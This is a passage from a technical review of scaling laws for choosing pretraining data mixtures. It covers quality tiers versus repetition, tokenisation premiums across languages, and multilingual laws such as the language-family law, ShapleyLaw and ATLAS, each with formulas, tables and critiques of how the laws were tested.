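A developer can sometimes avoid repetition by accepting lower-quality text. In one experiment by Sedova and colleagues, the top 1% of a web corpus supplied only 26 million tokens and gave a loss of 2.80 after 30 billion training tokens. Text from the next 9% gave 2.33. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *InfoLaw*, developed a law at ByteDance for this choice between quality and repetition. They divided English web text into six quality tiers and calculated the information that a model gains from training:

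I = log D × Σ_i f_i U_i (1 − exp(−λ(N) r_i / log D))

For tier i, U_i is the number of distinct tokens used, r_i is the number of passes, and f_i is the value of a token. In the fit, a token in one tier is worth about 40% as much as a token in the tier above. λ(N) rises with model size, so larger models exhaust a text in fewer passes. The loss is a power law in I, with no constant E.

The team fitted InfoLaw to 27 runs, covering three mixtures and nine model sizes from 252 million to 1.2 billion parameters. They then used it to predict runs with new mixtures, models of up to 7 billion parameters and up to 425 billion tokens. The average error was 0.15% and the largest was 0.96%. This test extrapolated much further than the German one, where the held-out model was only 1.6 times the size of the largest fitted model.

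The two results are not directly comparable, however, because InfoLaw predicts a loss calculated from five benchmarks, and its paper reports neither wasted tokens nor tests on different languages. Despite the low average error, the correlation between predicted and observed losses was only 0.76 across 25 new mixtures at 1.2 billion parameters. The mixture InfoLaw recommended for a 2.5-billion-parameter model did beat the standard mixtures it was compared with.

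The InfoLaw paper also recommends mixtures for a corpus of 500 billion tokens, of which 25 billion are in the top tier. The number of passes over that tier follows from its weight in the mixture.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Weight of top tier | Passes over top tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 billion | 300 billion | 75.8% | 9 |
| 1.2 billion | 1 trillion | 49.6% | 20 |
| 7 billion | 300 billion | 54.8% | 7 |
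| 7 billion | 1 trillion | 39.5% | 16 |

As in the German experiments, the best number of passes rises with the number of training tokens and falls with model size. These are predictions from the law, not results from trained models.

### Matching the number of passes in short runs

Repetition can also mislead a developer who chooses a mixture with short trial runs. At the same weight, a run with a sixteenth of the tokens makes a sixteenth as many passes over a scarce source, which hides the harm from repetition and makes too high a weight look best. Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026) correct this in *Repetition Mismatch* by also cutting every source to a sixteenth of its size, which keeps r the same.

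The test mixtures combined web text with about 117 million tokens of Wikipedia articles. For a model with 1.17 billion parameters, the weight chosen from ordinary short runs was 0.85 away from the best one. Matching the repetition reduced this error to 0.10. Fitting a trend through ordinary runs of two lengths gave an error of 0.09, but needed 19% of the final run's tokens instead of about 6%. For the smallest model, with 30 million parameters, matching raised the error of the single-length prediction from 0.25 to 0.55. The trial runs used the same model size as the final run, so the method corrects for a shorter run but not for a smaller model.

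## Laws by language family and by individual language

Text is scarce for most languages. The corpus in *Scaling Laws for Multilingual Language Models* (He, Benhaim and colleagues, 2024) had 1,390 billion tokens of English, 95 billion of Russian and only 2 billion of Marathi. Cross-lingual transfer also complicates the mixture problem, because training on one language can help or harm another. Mixture weights and losses are hard to compare across languages because the amount of text in a token varies by language.

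### What a token is worth in different languages

A tokeniser usually has whole words in its vocabulary for languages that were common in the text used to build it, and cuts other languages into shorter pieces, sometimes single bytes. A language's tokenisation premium is the number of tokens its sentences need divided by the number the same sentences need in English. *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) measures it on 997 translated sentences. Shan, a language of Myanmar, needs 19 times as many tokens as English with the tokeniser of GPT-2 and GPT-3, but less than half as many as English with Multilingual BERT's.

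For Bengali, *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (2026) reports a premium of 1.56 with GPT-4o's tokeniser and about 4.5 with those of Qwen2.5 and Mistral. If Bengali makes up 9% of a mixture's tokens, it therefore carries about as much content as English would in 5.8% of the tokens with GPT-4o's tokeniser, and in 2% with the other two.

Unequal training data for the tokeniser only partly explains why some languages need more tokens than others for the same content. Arnett, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities*, built about 7,000 tokenisers, each for one of 97 languages. Token counts still varied widely between languages when the amount of training data and the vocabulary size were matched. Choosing a different vocabulary size for each language reduced the gaps, as did allowing tokens to extend across spaces.

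### Comparing losses between languages

Loss per token and perplexity depend on the tokeniser, so they can mislead even within one language. *Evaluating Dedicated Monolingual and Joint Multilingual Causal Models for Dravidian Languages* (2026) reports that, on Telugu, a multilingual model had better perplexity than a Telugu-only model (39.7 against 42.3) but worse bits per byte (0.409 against 0.373). These figures imply that the multilingual tokeniser split the same text into about 12% more tokens.

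Bits per byte works here because both models are scored on the same Telugu text. It doesn't work between languages, because some scripts need three bytes for a character and English needs one. *Apples to Apples?* (2026) compares six measures on 50 small models covering ten languages and five vocabulary sizes. Rankings by five of the measures mostly followed the number of tokens, bytes or characters in the text, with absolute rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.94. The sixth measure, total loss on translated sentences, had no significant correlation with any of these counts.

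Comparing languages on translations of the same text can still be misleading. *Confounding Factors in Relating Model Performance to Morphology* (2025) points out that two equally good English versions of a sentence can have different losses, so the choice of version can determine which language seems to be modelled better.

Another approach is the vocabulary-insensitive loss, from *Scaling Laws with Vocabulary* (2024). It compares the model with a predictor that ignores context and knows only how common each token is:

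L_u = −(1/T) Σ ln [p(token | context) / p(token)]

T is the number of tokens in the text. If a token makes up 0.1% of the corpus and the model gives it a probability of 0.2 in context, it contributes −ln(0.2/0.001), or −5.3. Averaged over a whole text, L_u is the model's ordinary loss minus the context-free predictor's loss, and lower is still better. Here are two invented languages, with losses in nats per token.

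| | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of the context-free predictor | 7.5 | 5.2 |
| Ordinary loss of the model | 2.8 | 0.6 |
| Vocabulary-insensitive loss | −4.7 | −4.6 |

The model's ordinary loss is much lower on language B because B's tokens are mostly short, common pieces, even though context helps about equally in both languages. L_u only partly corrects for this because it is still an average per token, so it also depends on how many tokens the text is split into. *ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2025) uses L_u for its multilingual law, but the two laws described below use ordinary loss.

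A developer who adds up the losses of several languages to choose a mixture is combining losses measured in different units. This problem does not affect a law for a single language and tokeniser, since all its losses are in the same unit.

### Evidence from translation models

Researchers studied language weights in translation models before they studied them in general language models. Fernandes, Ghorbani and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Multilingual Neural Machine Translation*, trained more than 200 models with 20 million to 1 billion parameters, not counting embeddings. Most of the models learned two tasks, such as English to German and English to Chinese, with the weight of each task between 5% and 95%. Text was plentiful and training continued almost until the loss stopped falling, so their law has no data term:

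L_i(N, h_i) = E_i + A_i(h_i) / N^α_i

The weight h_i changed the multiplier A_i but left the exponent and the irreducible loss about the same, so doubling the model's size removed about the same fraction of the reducible loss at every weight.

This makes it possible to express a task's weight as a share of the model. A model trained only on task i reaches the same loss with

N_eff = N × (A_i(1) / A_i(h_i))^(1/α_i)

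parameters. For example, if α_i is 0.3 and halving the weight raises A_i by 23%, N_eff is half of N. That is close to what the team found for translation out of English, where a model with weight h_i on a task did about as well as a single-task model of size h_i × N. Low weights did better than this. With a weight of 5%, German had the equivalent of more than 15% of the parameters. Translation into English benefited more from combining languages, and the equivalent figure there was above 30%.

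German did no better when trained alongside French than alongside Chinese, although French is much closer to German. This is weak evidence about languages with little data, because every task had at least 600 million sentence pairs, and French adds little when there is already that much German data.

The team also trained models to translate from English into German, French and Chinese together. The laws fitted to two-task models predicted these models' losses well, which suggests that a developer may not need to test every combination of languages. To cover untested weights, the team fitted a smooth formula for N_eff/N as a function of h_i. He et al. later criticised the translation law for being unable to predict losses at untested weights, but that criticism applies only to the version without this formula.

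### One law for each language family

He et al. extended the approach to general language models and 23 languages. A law with a separate weight for every language would need very many training runs. For example, the exponential law of Ye et al. would have 575 constants for 23 languages. He et al. instead sorted the languages into five groups.

| Family | Languages | Available tokens |
|---|---|---|
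| Germanic | English, German, Dutch, Danish | 1,463 billion |
| Romance | Spanish, French, Italian, Romanian, Catalan | 137 billion |
| Slavic | Russian, Ukrainian, Slovak, Serbian, Croatian | 127 billion |
| Indic | Hindi, Bengali, Nepali, Marathi, Tamil, Telugu, Kannada, Malayalam | 41 billion |
| Sino-Tibetan | Chinese | 67 billion |

They then assumed that a family's loss depends on its own share of the training tokens and not on the split among the other families. To check this, they held Romance at 20% or 50% and varied the split of the remainder between Germanic and Slavic. The Romance loss hardly changed, and three more combinations of families gave the same result. When they instead formed random groups and put Indic languages in two of them, the loss of one group fell as the share of the other rose.

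The check supports the assumption for these families, but it doesn't show that there is no transfer between them. Raising the Germanic share lowered the Slavic share by the same amount, so if both families help Romance equally, the effects of the two changes on Romance would cancel out.

With this assumption, the law for family i is

L_i(N, D, h_i) = (E_i + A_i / N^α_i + B_i / D^β_i) × h_i^(−γ_i)

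The part in brackets is a Chinchilla law for a model trained only on that family, with D as the total number of training tokens. The last factor raises the loss as the family's share falls. Each family has six constants, for a total of 30. The law has the same structure as BiMix, with an added term for model size.

The team trained more than 100 models in four sizes, from 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters without embeddings. On logarithmic axes, loss against share gave nearly parallel lines for different model sizes and training lengths, so γ_i could be the same for all of them. The assumption also made the experiments cheaper, since one run on two families provides a measurement for each. For five families at five shares, the team needed 15 runs instead of 25. These are the values for 397 million parameters and 50 billion tokens:

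| Family | Loss when trained alone (nats) | γ | Effect of doubling the share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germanic | 2.829 | 0.068 | −4.6% |
| Romance | 2.186 | 0.080 | −5.4% |
| Slavic | 1.314 | 0.094 | −6.3% |
| Chinese | 1.557 | 0.109 | −7.3% |
| Indic | 0.635 | 0.131 | −8.7% |

The formula can't hold far outside the range of the runs. At a share of zero it gives an infinite loss, as He and colleagues acknowledge. It also multiplies E_i by the share factor, so for Romance a 20% share would add 0.17 nats to the loss even with unlimited parameters and data, far above the theoretical limit for a domain in the mixture. The fitted E for both Slavic and Indic is 0.001, which is impossibly low for real text, so the constants mean little individually.

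### The best shares

Let w_i be the importance of family i to the developer, and L*_i the part of the law in brackets. The best shares minimise

Σ_i w_i L*_i h_i^(−γ_i)

while adding up to one. As with the laws of Shukor and colleagues, the derivative at the minimum is the same for every family. Apart from its sign, it is

w_i L*_i γ_i h_i^(−(1 + γ_i))

Because the γ_i are small, the exponent is close to −1, and the best shares are approximately

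h_i ≈ w_i L*_i γ_i / Σ_j w_j L*_j γ_j

He and colleagues tried two ways of setting the importance. With every w_i equal to 1, the target is the plain sum of the losses. With w_i = 1/L*_i, each loss is measured relative to the loss of a model trained on that family alone. L*_i then cancels out, and the best shares are roughly proportional to γ_i at every model size and training length. For models with 85 million parameters, the results were very different:

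| Family | Best share, plain sum | Best share, relative losses |
|---|---|---|
| Romance | 24.6% | 16.6% |
| Slavic | 18.0% | 18.9% |
| Indic | 12.4% | 29.8% |
| Germanic | 23.1% | 12.7% |
| Chinese | 21.8% | 22.0% |

The share for Indic more than doubles. Its loss of 0.635 nats is low largely because the tokeniser cuts Indic scripts into many small pieces, so improving it does little to reduce a plain sum of losses. A developer who used the plain sum and switched to a tokeniser with better coverage of Hindi would get a different "best" mixture for the same text and users. Relative losses are the more sensible target, though using them still assumes that a 1% improvement is equally valuable in every family.

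### From 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters

The team trained models on these shares and on three simpler mixtures: equal shares, shares proportional to the available tokens, and shares proportional to the square root of that number. For these, they counted Germanic as 152 billion tokens because they had capped English at half of the family. Each run used 50 billion tokens. The table shows the sum over the five families, where lower is better.

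| Mixture | Plain sum, 85 million | Relative losses, 85 million | Relative losses, 1.2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 10.974 | 5.912 | 5.946 |
| Proportional to tokens | 11.025 | 6.017 | 5.982 |
| Square root | 11.012 | 5.950 | 5.970 |
| From the law | 10.969 | 5.895 | 5.904 |

The law's mixture is best in every column, but at 85 million parameters it beats equal shares on the plain sum of losses by only 0.001 nats per family, far less than the effect of changing the random seed. The clearest gain is at 1.2 billion parameters, where relative losses are 0.7% lower than with equal shares.

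For the plain sum, the shares found at 85 million parameters also beat the three simple mixtures at 1.2 billion, and did about as well as shares calculated for the larger size. The larger model is 14 times the size of the smaller one, though He and colleagues describe it as several orders of magnitude bigger. The experiment tested whether the shares carry over to a larger model, but not whether the law can predict that model's loss. To test prediction, the team fitted the law to the 80% of measurements with the highest losses and predicted the rest, without holding out a model size.

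### What the grouping hides

Grouping means the developer chooses five shares instead of 23, and it pools languages with too little data to study alone. Within each family, He and colleagues used a fixed rule that makes each language's share proportional to the square root of its available tokens. This gives Catalan about 7.5% of the Romance tokens, compared with 2.4% if shares matched supply. The law predicts only the loss of the family as a whole, so it can't show whether this rule is a good choice. A different split within the family could improve Spanish and worsen Catalan without changing the predicted loss.

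The groups are also not all language families. Tamil, Telugu, Kannada and Malayalam are Dravidian languages, unrelated to Hindi and Bengali, and each has its own script.

### Chinese, Spanish and Japanese

Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ShapleyLaw*, challenged the assumption that a language family's loss depends only on that family's own share of the training data. They trained two models with 684 million parameters on 100 billion tokens each. The first model's data was 50% Chinese, 49.5% Spanish and 0.5% Japanese, and the second's swapped the Spanish and Japanese shares. All three languages belong to different families, so the family law predicts the same Chinese loss for both models. The model with more Japanese did much better on Chinese, which they attribute to the large vocabulary that Chinese and Japanese share.

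A second experiment kept Chinese at 5% and varied the split between Spanish and Japanese across several models with 50 million parameters. The family law explained none of the variation in the Chinese loss.

These results are consistent with the measurements of He and colleagues, who had no Japanese data. When they held Chinese fixed, they varied Germanic and Slavic, which differ from Chinese about equally. The assumption can therefore hold for one set of languages and fail for another. Longpre and colleagues also found that the family law extrapolated poorly to larger models.

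### Dividing the credit among languages

Cao and colleagues measure transfer with Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint gain among the players who produced it. Here the players are the training languages, and the gain is the reduction in loss on one target language. A language's Shapley value is the further reduction from adding it to the training mixture, averaged over every order in which the languages could be added.

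Suppose the target is Chinese. Training on Chinese alone lowers the loss by 3.0 nats, Japanese alone lowers it by 1.8, and both together lower it by 3.4. (The numbers are invented.)

| Order | Added by Chinese | Added by Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese first | 3.0 | 0.4 |
| Japanese first | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 2.3 | 1.1 |

The two values add up to the joint gain of 3.4. The value for Japanese is smaller than its solo gain because much of what the model learns about Chinese from Japanese data, it can also learn from Chinese data.

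The team then rescales the values so that the most helpful language gets 1:

φ_ij = exp(value of language i for target j − highest value for target j)

In the example, Chinese gets 1 and Japanese gets e^(−1.2), or 0.30. The rescaled value is always positive, so even a language that contributes nothing is treated as contributing something. Two other ways of rescaling avoid this but gave larger prediction errors.

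Exact Shapley values require training a model on every possible set of languages, or 127 models for seven languages and 1,023 for ten. Cao and colleagues therefore estimate them from a single training run with equal shares of each language. At each step, they measure how well the parameter change from language i agrees with the direction that would lower the loss on language j, then sum this agreement over the run. For seven languages, the estimates had a correlation of 0.94 with the exact values. Prediction errors were similar to those from the exact values for most languages but more than doubled for French and Korean.

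### A law for each language

The law for target language j replaces the family's share with a weighted sum over all the training languages:

L_j(N, D, h) = (E_j + A_j / N^α_j + B_j / D^β_j) × Θ_j^(−γ_j), where Θ_j = Σ_i h_i φ_ij

If φ_ij were zero for every pair of different languages, this would be the family law with one language per family. Positive values keep the predicted loss finite even for a language with no training data.

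If φ is 0.30 for Japanese and 0.10 for Spanish, the two mixtures with 50% Chinese have different values of Θ for Chinese: 0.551 with 49.5% Spanish and 0.649 with 49.5% Japanese. With a γ of 0.1, the predicted Chinese loss is 1.6% lower in the mixture with 49.5% Japanese.

The φ values come from a model with 50 million parameters, and the law uses them at every model size. The team checked this by recalculating them at 243 million parameters for six languages. For pairs of different languages, the two sets of values had a correlation of 0.989.

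### Predicting the loss

The main experiments covered ten languages from eight families, using models with 50, 243, 684 and 1,460 million parameters, excluding embeddings. Cao and colleagues held out some runs but do not state which model sizes these used. On a normalised scale, the average error on the held-out runs was 0.021 for Chinese, 0.010 for Spanish and 0.006 for Japanese.

In a later test that is easier to interpret, the team fitted the law to the four smaller model sizes and held out every run at 3.17 billion parameters. The prediction errors for the held-out runs ranged from 0.004 for English to 0.018 for Korean. The law predicted the larger size well, but that size was only 2.2 times the largest in the fit, and the test covered only four mixtures.

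There is less evidence on training length and on scarce languages. The main runs all used 100 billion tokens, so they can't separate the data term from E_j. Training became unstable when any language in a random mixture had 1.5 billion tokens or fewer, so the team excluded those mixtures, although many languages have less text than that.

### Choosing a mixture

Cao and colleagues then used several laws to choose mixtures for a model with 243 million parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, and trained a model on each mixture. The table shows the sum of the losses over the ten languages, both raw and relative to monolingual models.

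| Mixture | Plain sum | Relative losses |
|---|---|---|
| ShapleyLaw | 24.108 | 11.813 |
| Equal | 24.440 | 11.985 |
| Square root of available tokens | 24.683 | 12.180 |
| Family law | 24.749 | 12.153 |
| Exponential law of Ye and colleagues | 25.330 | 12.304 |
| ATLAS | 25.353 | 12.518 |
| Law of Shukor and colleagues | 25.544 | 12.592 |

The average loss per language is 0.064 nats lower with ShapleyLaw than with the family law, and 0.033 nats lower than with equal shares. Both gaps are larger than the usual effect of a random seed. Six of the eight families had only one language, so the family law did worse mainly because it ignores transfer, not because it groups languages together.

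For the plain sum, ShapleyLaw allocated 26% to English and 20% to Chinese, but only 1.5% each to French and Spanish. The small shares make sense if the model can learn much of what it needs for French and Spanish from English and German data, but a developer with many French users might not want to depend on that transfer.

Every fitted law except ShapleyLaw did worse than equal shares. Some of the competing laws may have been fitted to too few suitable mixtures, so the ranking is not a fair test of their formulas. The comparison also used a model size from the main experiments, so it doesn't show that the recommended mixture would still be best for a larger model.

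On HellaSwag in five languages, the mixture from ShapleyLaw had the highest average accuracy, 35.6%, compared with 35.5% for a mixture using the proportions of the public FineWeb-2 corpus. The ShapleyLaw mixture was 95.7% English and 4% Croatian, with 0.1% each for German, French and Spanish. A mixture can therefore have the highest average accuracy across languages while containing very little data in most of them.

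## The ATLAS law: transfer between languages and the cost of adding them

ATLAS, like ShapleyLaw, gives each language its own law, but it estimates transfer as the number of target-language tokens that the text in other languages is worth. Longpre and colleagues fitted it in the largest public study of multilingual scaling so far, with 774 training runs and models of 10 million to 8 billion parameters. They trained on MADLAD-400, a web corpus with more than 400 languages, and measured the loss on 48 of them.

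Most of the runs used far fewer languages. The model trained on one language in 260 runs, on two in 240, and on equal shares of 4 to 50 languages in 120. Another 20 runs used a mixture called Unimax, which covers all of the corpus's languages, and 134 continued training a Unimax model on a single language. Unimax gives English 5% of the tokens and about 50 other languages 1.42% each. The rest get less because they have less text. Yoruba's share is 0.06%, or 600 million tokens in a trillion-token run.

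### Converting other languages into target tokens

ATLAS keeps the Chinchilla formula but replaces D with effective data:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D_eff^β

D_eff = S(D_t) + Σ_i τ_i S(D_i) + τ_other S(D_other)

D_t is the number of training tokens in the target language. The sum covers up to three other languages, each with its own weight τ_i, and D_other counts all remaining tokens, which share one weight. S is the saturating function from the 2023 law for repeated data.

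Suppose the target is Catalan, no text repeats, and the weights are as follows. (All the numbers are invented.)

| Training data | Tokens | Weight | Effective tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catalan | 10 billion | 1 | 10.0 billion |
| Spanish | 20 billion | 0.30 | 6.0 billion |
| French | 20 billion | 0.15 | 3.0 billion |
| Italian | 10 billion | 0.20 | 2.0 billion |
| All others | 40 billion | 0.02 | 0.8 billion |
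| Total | 100 billion | | 21.8 billion |

The law then predicts the same Catalan loss as for a model of equal size trained on 21.8 billion tokens of Catalan alone.

With three named languages, the law has ten constants for each target language: the five from Chinchilla, four weights and one λ for repetition. Naming the three languages that most often appeared alongside the target in the training mixtures worked better than naming the languages the team expected to help the target most.

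The formula makes two strong assumptions. It assumes that languages substitute for each other at a fixed rate, so a billion tokens of Spanish count as 300 million of Catalan whether the model has seen a little Catalan or a lot. It also assumes that the mixture has no effect on the capacity term A / N^α. If all the weights are positive, adding text in any language can only lower the predicted loss, so the law needs a negative weight to represent harm from another language.

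### Tests on larger models and new mixtures

The team fitted ATLAS and several older laws, each time leaving out a different part of the data. The table shows R² averaged over eight languages for multilingual training.

| Law | Random 20% of data | New model sizes | Longest training | Most compute | New mixtures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, target tokens only | 0.64 | −0.99 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
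| Family law | 0.67 | −0.65 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| ATLAS, target tokens only | 0.70 | −0.75 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| ATLAS, plus one weight for all other tokens | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.66 |
| ATLAS, plus separate weights for three languages | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.82 |

The last three rows show which part of ATLAS produces which gain. Allowing for repetition, the only difference between the first and third rows, helps a little. Counting the other languages' tokens with a single weight accounts for the whole improvement in R² on new model sizes, from −0.75 to 0.89, but hardly helps with new mixtures. Giving three languages separate weights raises R² on new mixtures from 0.66 to 0.82 but doesn't help with new sizes. This makes sense because separate weights are useful only when the mixture of languages changes.

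The Chinchilla score of −0.99 understates how well the old law does, because D here counted only target-language tokens. After 100 billion tokens of Unimax, a model has trained on 1.42 billion tokens of French and 98.58 billion of everything else, but this version of the law predicts the same loss as for a model trained on the French alone. The comparison omits the version that counts every token in full, which would also be wrong because it would make a token of Hindi as useful as a token of French for predicting French. A fairer baseline is the row with a single weight for all other tokens, which is close to a Chinchilla law with one sensible correction and does just as well as the full ATLAS law at new model sizes.

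The family law was also at a disadvantage, because He et al. designed it to predict the loss of a whole language family and this test applied it to individual languages.

The held-out model sizes were 660 million and 8 billion parameters. The smaller size is well inside the range of the fit, so predicting it is interpolation. The larger size is about twice that of the next largest model in the study, which has 4.3 billion parameters. The R² of 0.89 combines both sizes, so it doesn't measure the law's accuracy on the larger one alone.

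The test on new mixtures has a more serious limitation. The team fitted the law to runs with one language, two languages or the Unimax mixture, then predicted all the others, which had 4 to 50 languages in equal shares. This is a hard test of predictions for new combinations of languages, but it does not show whether the law can predict the effect of giving one language 30% of the mixture instead of 10%, which a developer choosing weights needs to know. This may be one reason ATLAS did worse than equal shares when Cao and colleagues used it to choose a mixture.

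For models trained on one language, ATLAS has a smaller advantage. At new model sizes its R² was 0.88, compared with 0.78 for the 2023 law for repeated data and 0.68 for Chinchilla. On the other tests Chinchilla was equal or slightly better. ATLAS is easier to fit than the 2023 law, which needs many measurements both before and after the model has gone through all the text once. These are hard to collect because a model runs out of Swahili text almost immediately but needs 2.8 trillion tokens to get through the English text.

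### Different exponents for the same language

The team also fitted separate laws for six languages under three conditions: a tokeniser built for that language alone, a tokeniser shared by all languages, and the shared tokeniser with the Unimax mixture. In every fit, N and D had the same exponent.

| Language | Distinct tokens | Own tokeniser | Shared tokeniser | Unimax mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
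| English | 2.8 trillion | 0.41 | 0.63 | 0.16 |
| Russian | 705 billion | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.20 |
| French | 363 billion | 0.64 | 0.45 | 0.19 |
| Chinese | 125 billion | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| Hindi | 7.9 billion | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.18 |
| Swahili | 0.77 billion | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.18 |

Longpre and colleagues conclude that the languages scale in much the same way, because the curves for the best model size and training length are nearly parallel. That is a fair reading of the plots, but the fitted constants don't support a finer comparison. French appears to scale much faster than English with its own tokeniser, but English appears to scale faster with the shared one. A new tokeniser is unlikely to have such opposite effects on two similar languages, so the fits probably don't determine the exponents reliably. For Unimax, the fitted irreducible loss, E, is zero for five of the six languages, and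 an E that is too low makes the exponents too low as well.

The plots also show that a model needs more compute to reach the same loss with the shared tokeniser than with its own, and still more with the Unimax mixture. The increase is largest for English, which suggests that English gains less from other languages than they gain from it.

### A score for transfer between two languages

To measure transfer directly, the team trained one model on the target language alone and another on equal amounts of the target and a second language, the source. It then compared how many tokens each needed to reach the same loss on the target. If the first model needs d_mono tokens and the second d_bi, the bilingual transfer score is

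score = (2 d_mono − d_bi) / d_mono = 2 − d_bi / d_mono

The score subtracts the ratio from 2 because only half of the bilingual model's tokens are in the target language. The published scores are for models with 2 billion parameters and a d_mono of 42 billion tokens. If a bilingual model matches that baseline after 70 billion tokens, the score is 2 − 70/42, or +0.33. The model has trained on only 35 billion tokens of the target language, so the 35 billion tokens of the source language have replaced 7 billion tokens of the target. In the ATLAS formula, this corresponds to a weight of 7/35, or 0.2, as long as no text repeats.

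| Bilingual tokens needed | Target tokens among them | Score | Equivalent ATLAS weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 billion | 21 billion | +1 | 1 |
| 70 billion | 35 billion | +0.33 | 0.20 |
| 84 billion | 42 billion | 0 | 0 |
| 126 billion | 63 billion | −1 | −0.33 |

Adding a second language saves compute on the target language only if the score is above 1, and the highest score in the study is about 0.5. In the second row, the score is positive, but the bilingual model still needs 67% more training than the model that used only the target. Transfer is therefore useful mainly when the target language has little text, or when the developer wants the model to know both languages anyway.

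### Measured and estimated scores

The full 38-by-38 matrix has 1,444 cells, 38 of which pair a language with itself. The team measured scores only for pairs among ten languages with plenty of text, using 45 bilingual models. Each model gives a score in both directions, for a total of 90, though a footnote in the paper gives 80. More than nine tenths of the matrix is estimated.

The estimates come from an experiment that needed less compute, with only one training run per source language. In each run, the team continued training a Unimax model on one language and recorded how the loss changed on all the others. They then fitted a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict the 90 measured scores from these changes. In cross-validation, its predictions for language pairs left out of the fit had an R² of 0.85 and a rank correlation of 0.88.

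These figures probably overstate the accuracy for the other 28 languages. When the model predicts a held-out pair such as French and German, it has usually learned from other pairs that include French or German. It has no measured pairs for Pashto or Gujarati. *Fixing the Foundation* (Kudugunta, 2026), a dissertation by one of the study's authors, gives the matrix in legible numbers, and some of the estimates are hard to believe. Pashto has an estimated score of −0.4 for Chinese, which would make it a better partner than Japanese, with a measured score of −0.6. Hebrew has an estimated score of 0.3 for English, above the 0.2 measured for French, German and Spanish.

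This matters because Mozilla Data Collective's *ATLAS Cross-Lingual Transfer Matrix* (2026) offers the matrix as a file for developers who are choosing training languages. The measured scores are a reasonable guide for models of about 2 billion parameters, but a developer working on a language with little text should test an estimated score before relying on it.

### Script, family and direction

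Related languages help each other most. Spanish and Portuguese have the highest scores, and pairs such as Swedish and Norwegian or Indonesian and Malay also score positively. Sharing a script or a language family raises the average score, but script has the larger effect. The average is −0.23 for pairs with the same script and −0.39 for pairs with different scripts. Longpre and colleagues suggest that languages with a shared script can share tokens, so a model can apply what it learns about a token in one language to the other.

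Both averages are negative, so most pairs of languages interfere with each other at this model size. English is among the five best partners for 19 of the 30 languages in the main chart, French for 16 and Spanish for 13. Even a language's best partners can interfere with it; for example, every score for Chinese as the target is negative, from −0.4 to −1.6.

Transfer in one direction also says little about transfer in the other. Across all pairs, the correlation between the two is −0.11. These are measured scores:

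| Languages | Effect of the first on the second | Effect of the second on the first |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish and Portuguese | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| French and Spanish | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| German and English | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Chinese and Japanese | −0.1 | −0.6 |
| Chinese and English | −0.1 | −1.0 |
| Chinese and Vietnamese | 0.0 | −1.6 |

Language pairs that share a script and family are the most symmetrical. In the last three rows, almost all the harm is to Chinese. A model trained on Chinese and English needs 63 billion tokens of Chinese to match one trained on 42 billion tokens of Chinese alone. Of the measured source languages, Japanese harms Chinese the least, which fits Cao and colleagues' finding that the two languages share useful vocabulary.

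Part of the asymmetry may arise because the score measures extra tokens rather than extra loss. If the loss on one language is falling very slowly by the time the model has seen 42 billion tokens, closing even a small gap in loss takes many tokens. The same interference could then produce a much lower score for that language than for a language whose loss is still falling quickly.

The scores also improve with model size. Those of helpful pairs rise slightly, and those of harmful pairs, such as English and Chinese, move closer to zero. A language that interferes at 2 billion parameters may therefore be nearly harmless in a much larger model, as we would expect if the languages are competing for limited capacity.

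### The curse of multilinguality

Researchers noticed this competition well before ATLAS. *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale* (2019) trained models of a fixed size on more and more languages, up to 100. At first, languages with little text improved because they benefited from related ones, but beyond a certain number of languages, performance fell on all of them. The paper called this the curse of multilinguality. It also found that a larger model trained on 30 languages could match a smaller one trained on seven, so the decline seemed to come from a lack of model capacity.

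*Lifting the Curse of Multilinguality* (2022) found that average performance got worse as languages were added, even when every language kept the same number of training examples. The decline there was therefore not caused by dividing a fixed number of tokens among more languages.

The largest earlier study, *When Is Multilinguality a Curse?* (2023), covered 250 languages using models with no more than 45 million parameters. It used 10,000 models, according to *TabiBERT* (2025). If adding languages hurts performance because model capacity is limited, the effect would be greatest in models this small.

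### A law for the number of languages

Longpre and colleagues put the number of languages, K, into the Chinchilla law:

L = L∞ + A K^φ / N^α + B K^ψ / D_t^β

L∞ is the irreducible loss and D_t is the number of tokens in each language, which is the same for all languages. With K = 1 this is the ordinary Chinchilla law. A positive φ means more languages take up more capacity. A negative ψ means each language needs less text of its own because the model also learns from the others.

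The fit used the 120 runs with 4 to 50 languages as well as runs with one or two. It gave φ = 0.11 and ψ = −0.04, with an R² of at least 0.87. Separate fits for eight languages gave similar values. Going from 1 language to 50, with the same model and number of tokens per language, raises the capacity term by 54% and lowers the data term by 14%.

Both effects are mild, but the 14% gain assumes that the developer trains on 50 times as many tokens in total. If the developer keeps the total fixed, each language gets fewer tokens and the data term rises.

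### Supporting four times as many languages

Suppose a developer wants to go from K languages to 4K without raising the loss on any of them. One way is to keep both terms of the law at their old values. For the capacity term this requires

(4K)^φ / N'^α = K^φ / N^α, so N' / N = 4^(φ/α)

and for the data term, in the same way,

D_t' / D_t = 4^(ψ/β)

There are now four times as many languages, so the total number of tokens grows by 4 × 4^(ψ/β) = 4^(1 + ψ/β). The fitted values of φ/α and ψ/β are 0.243 and −0.272, which gives

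- model size: 4^0.243 ≈ 1.40 times larger
- total tokens: 4^0.728 ≈ 2.74 times more
- compute: 1.40 × 2.74 ≈ 3.84 times more
- tokens per language: 2.74 / 4 ≈ 0.69 of the old number, or about 31% fewer (the paper rounds this to 32%)

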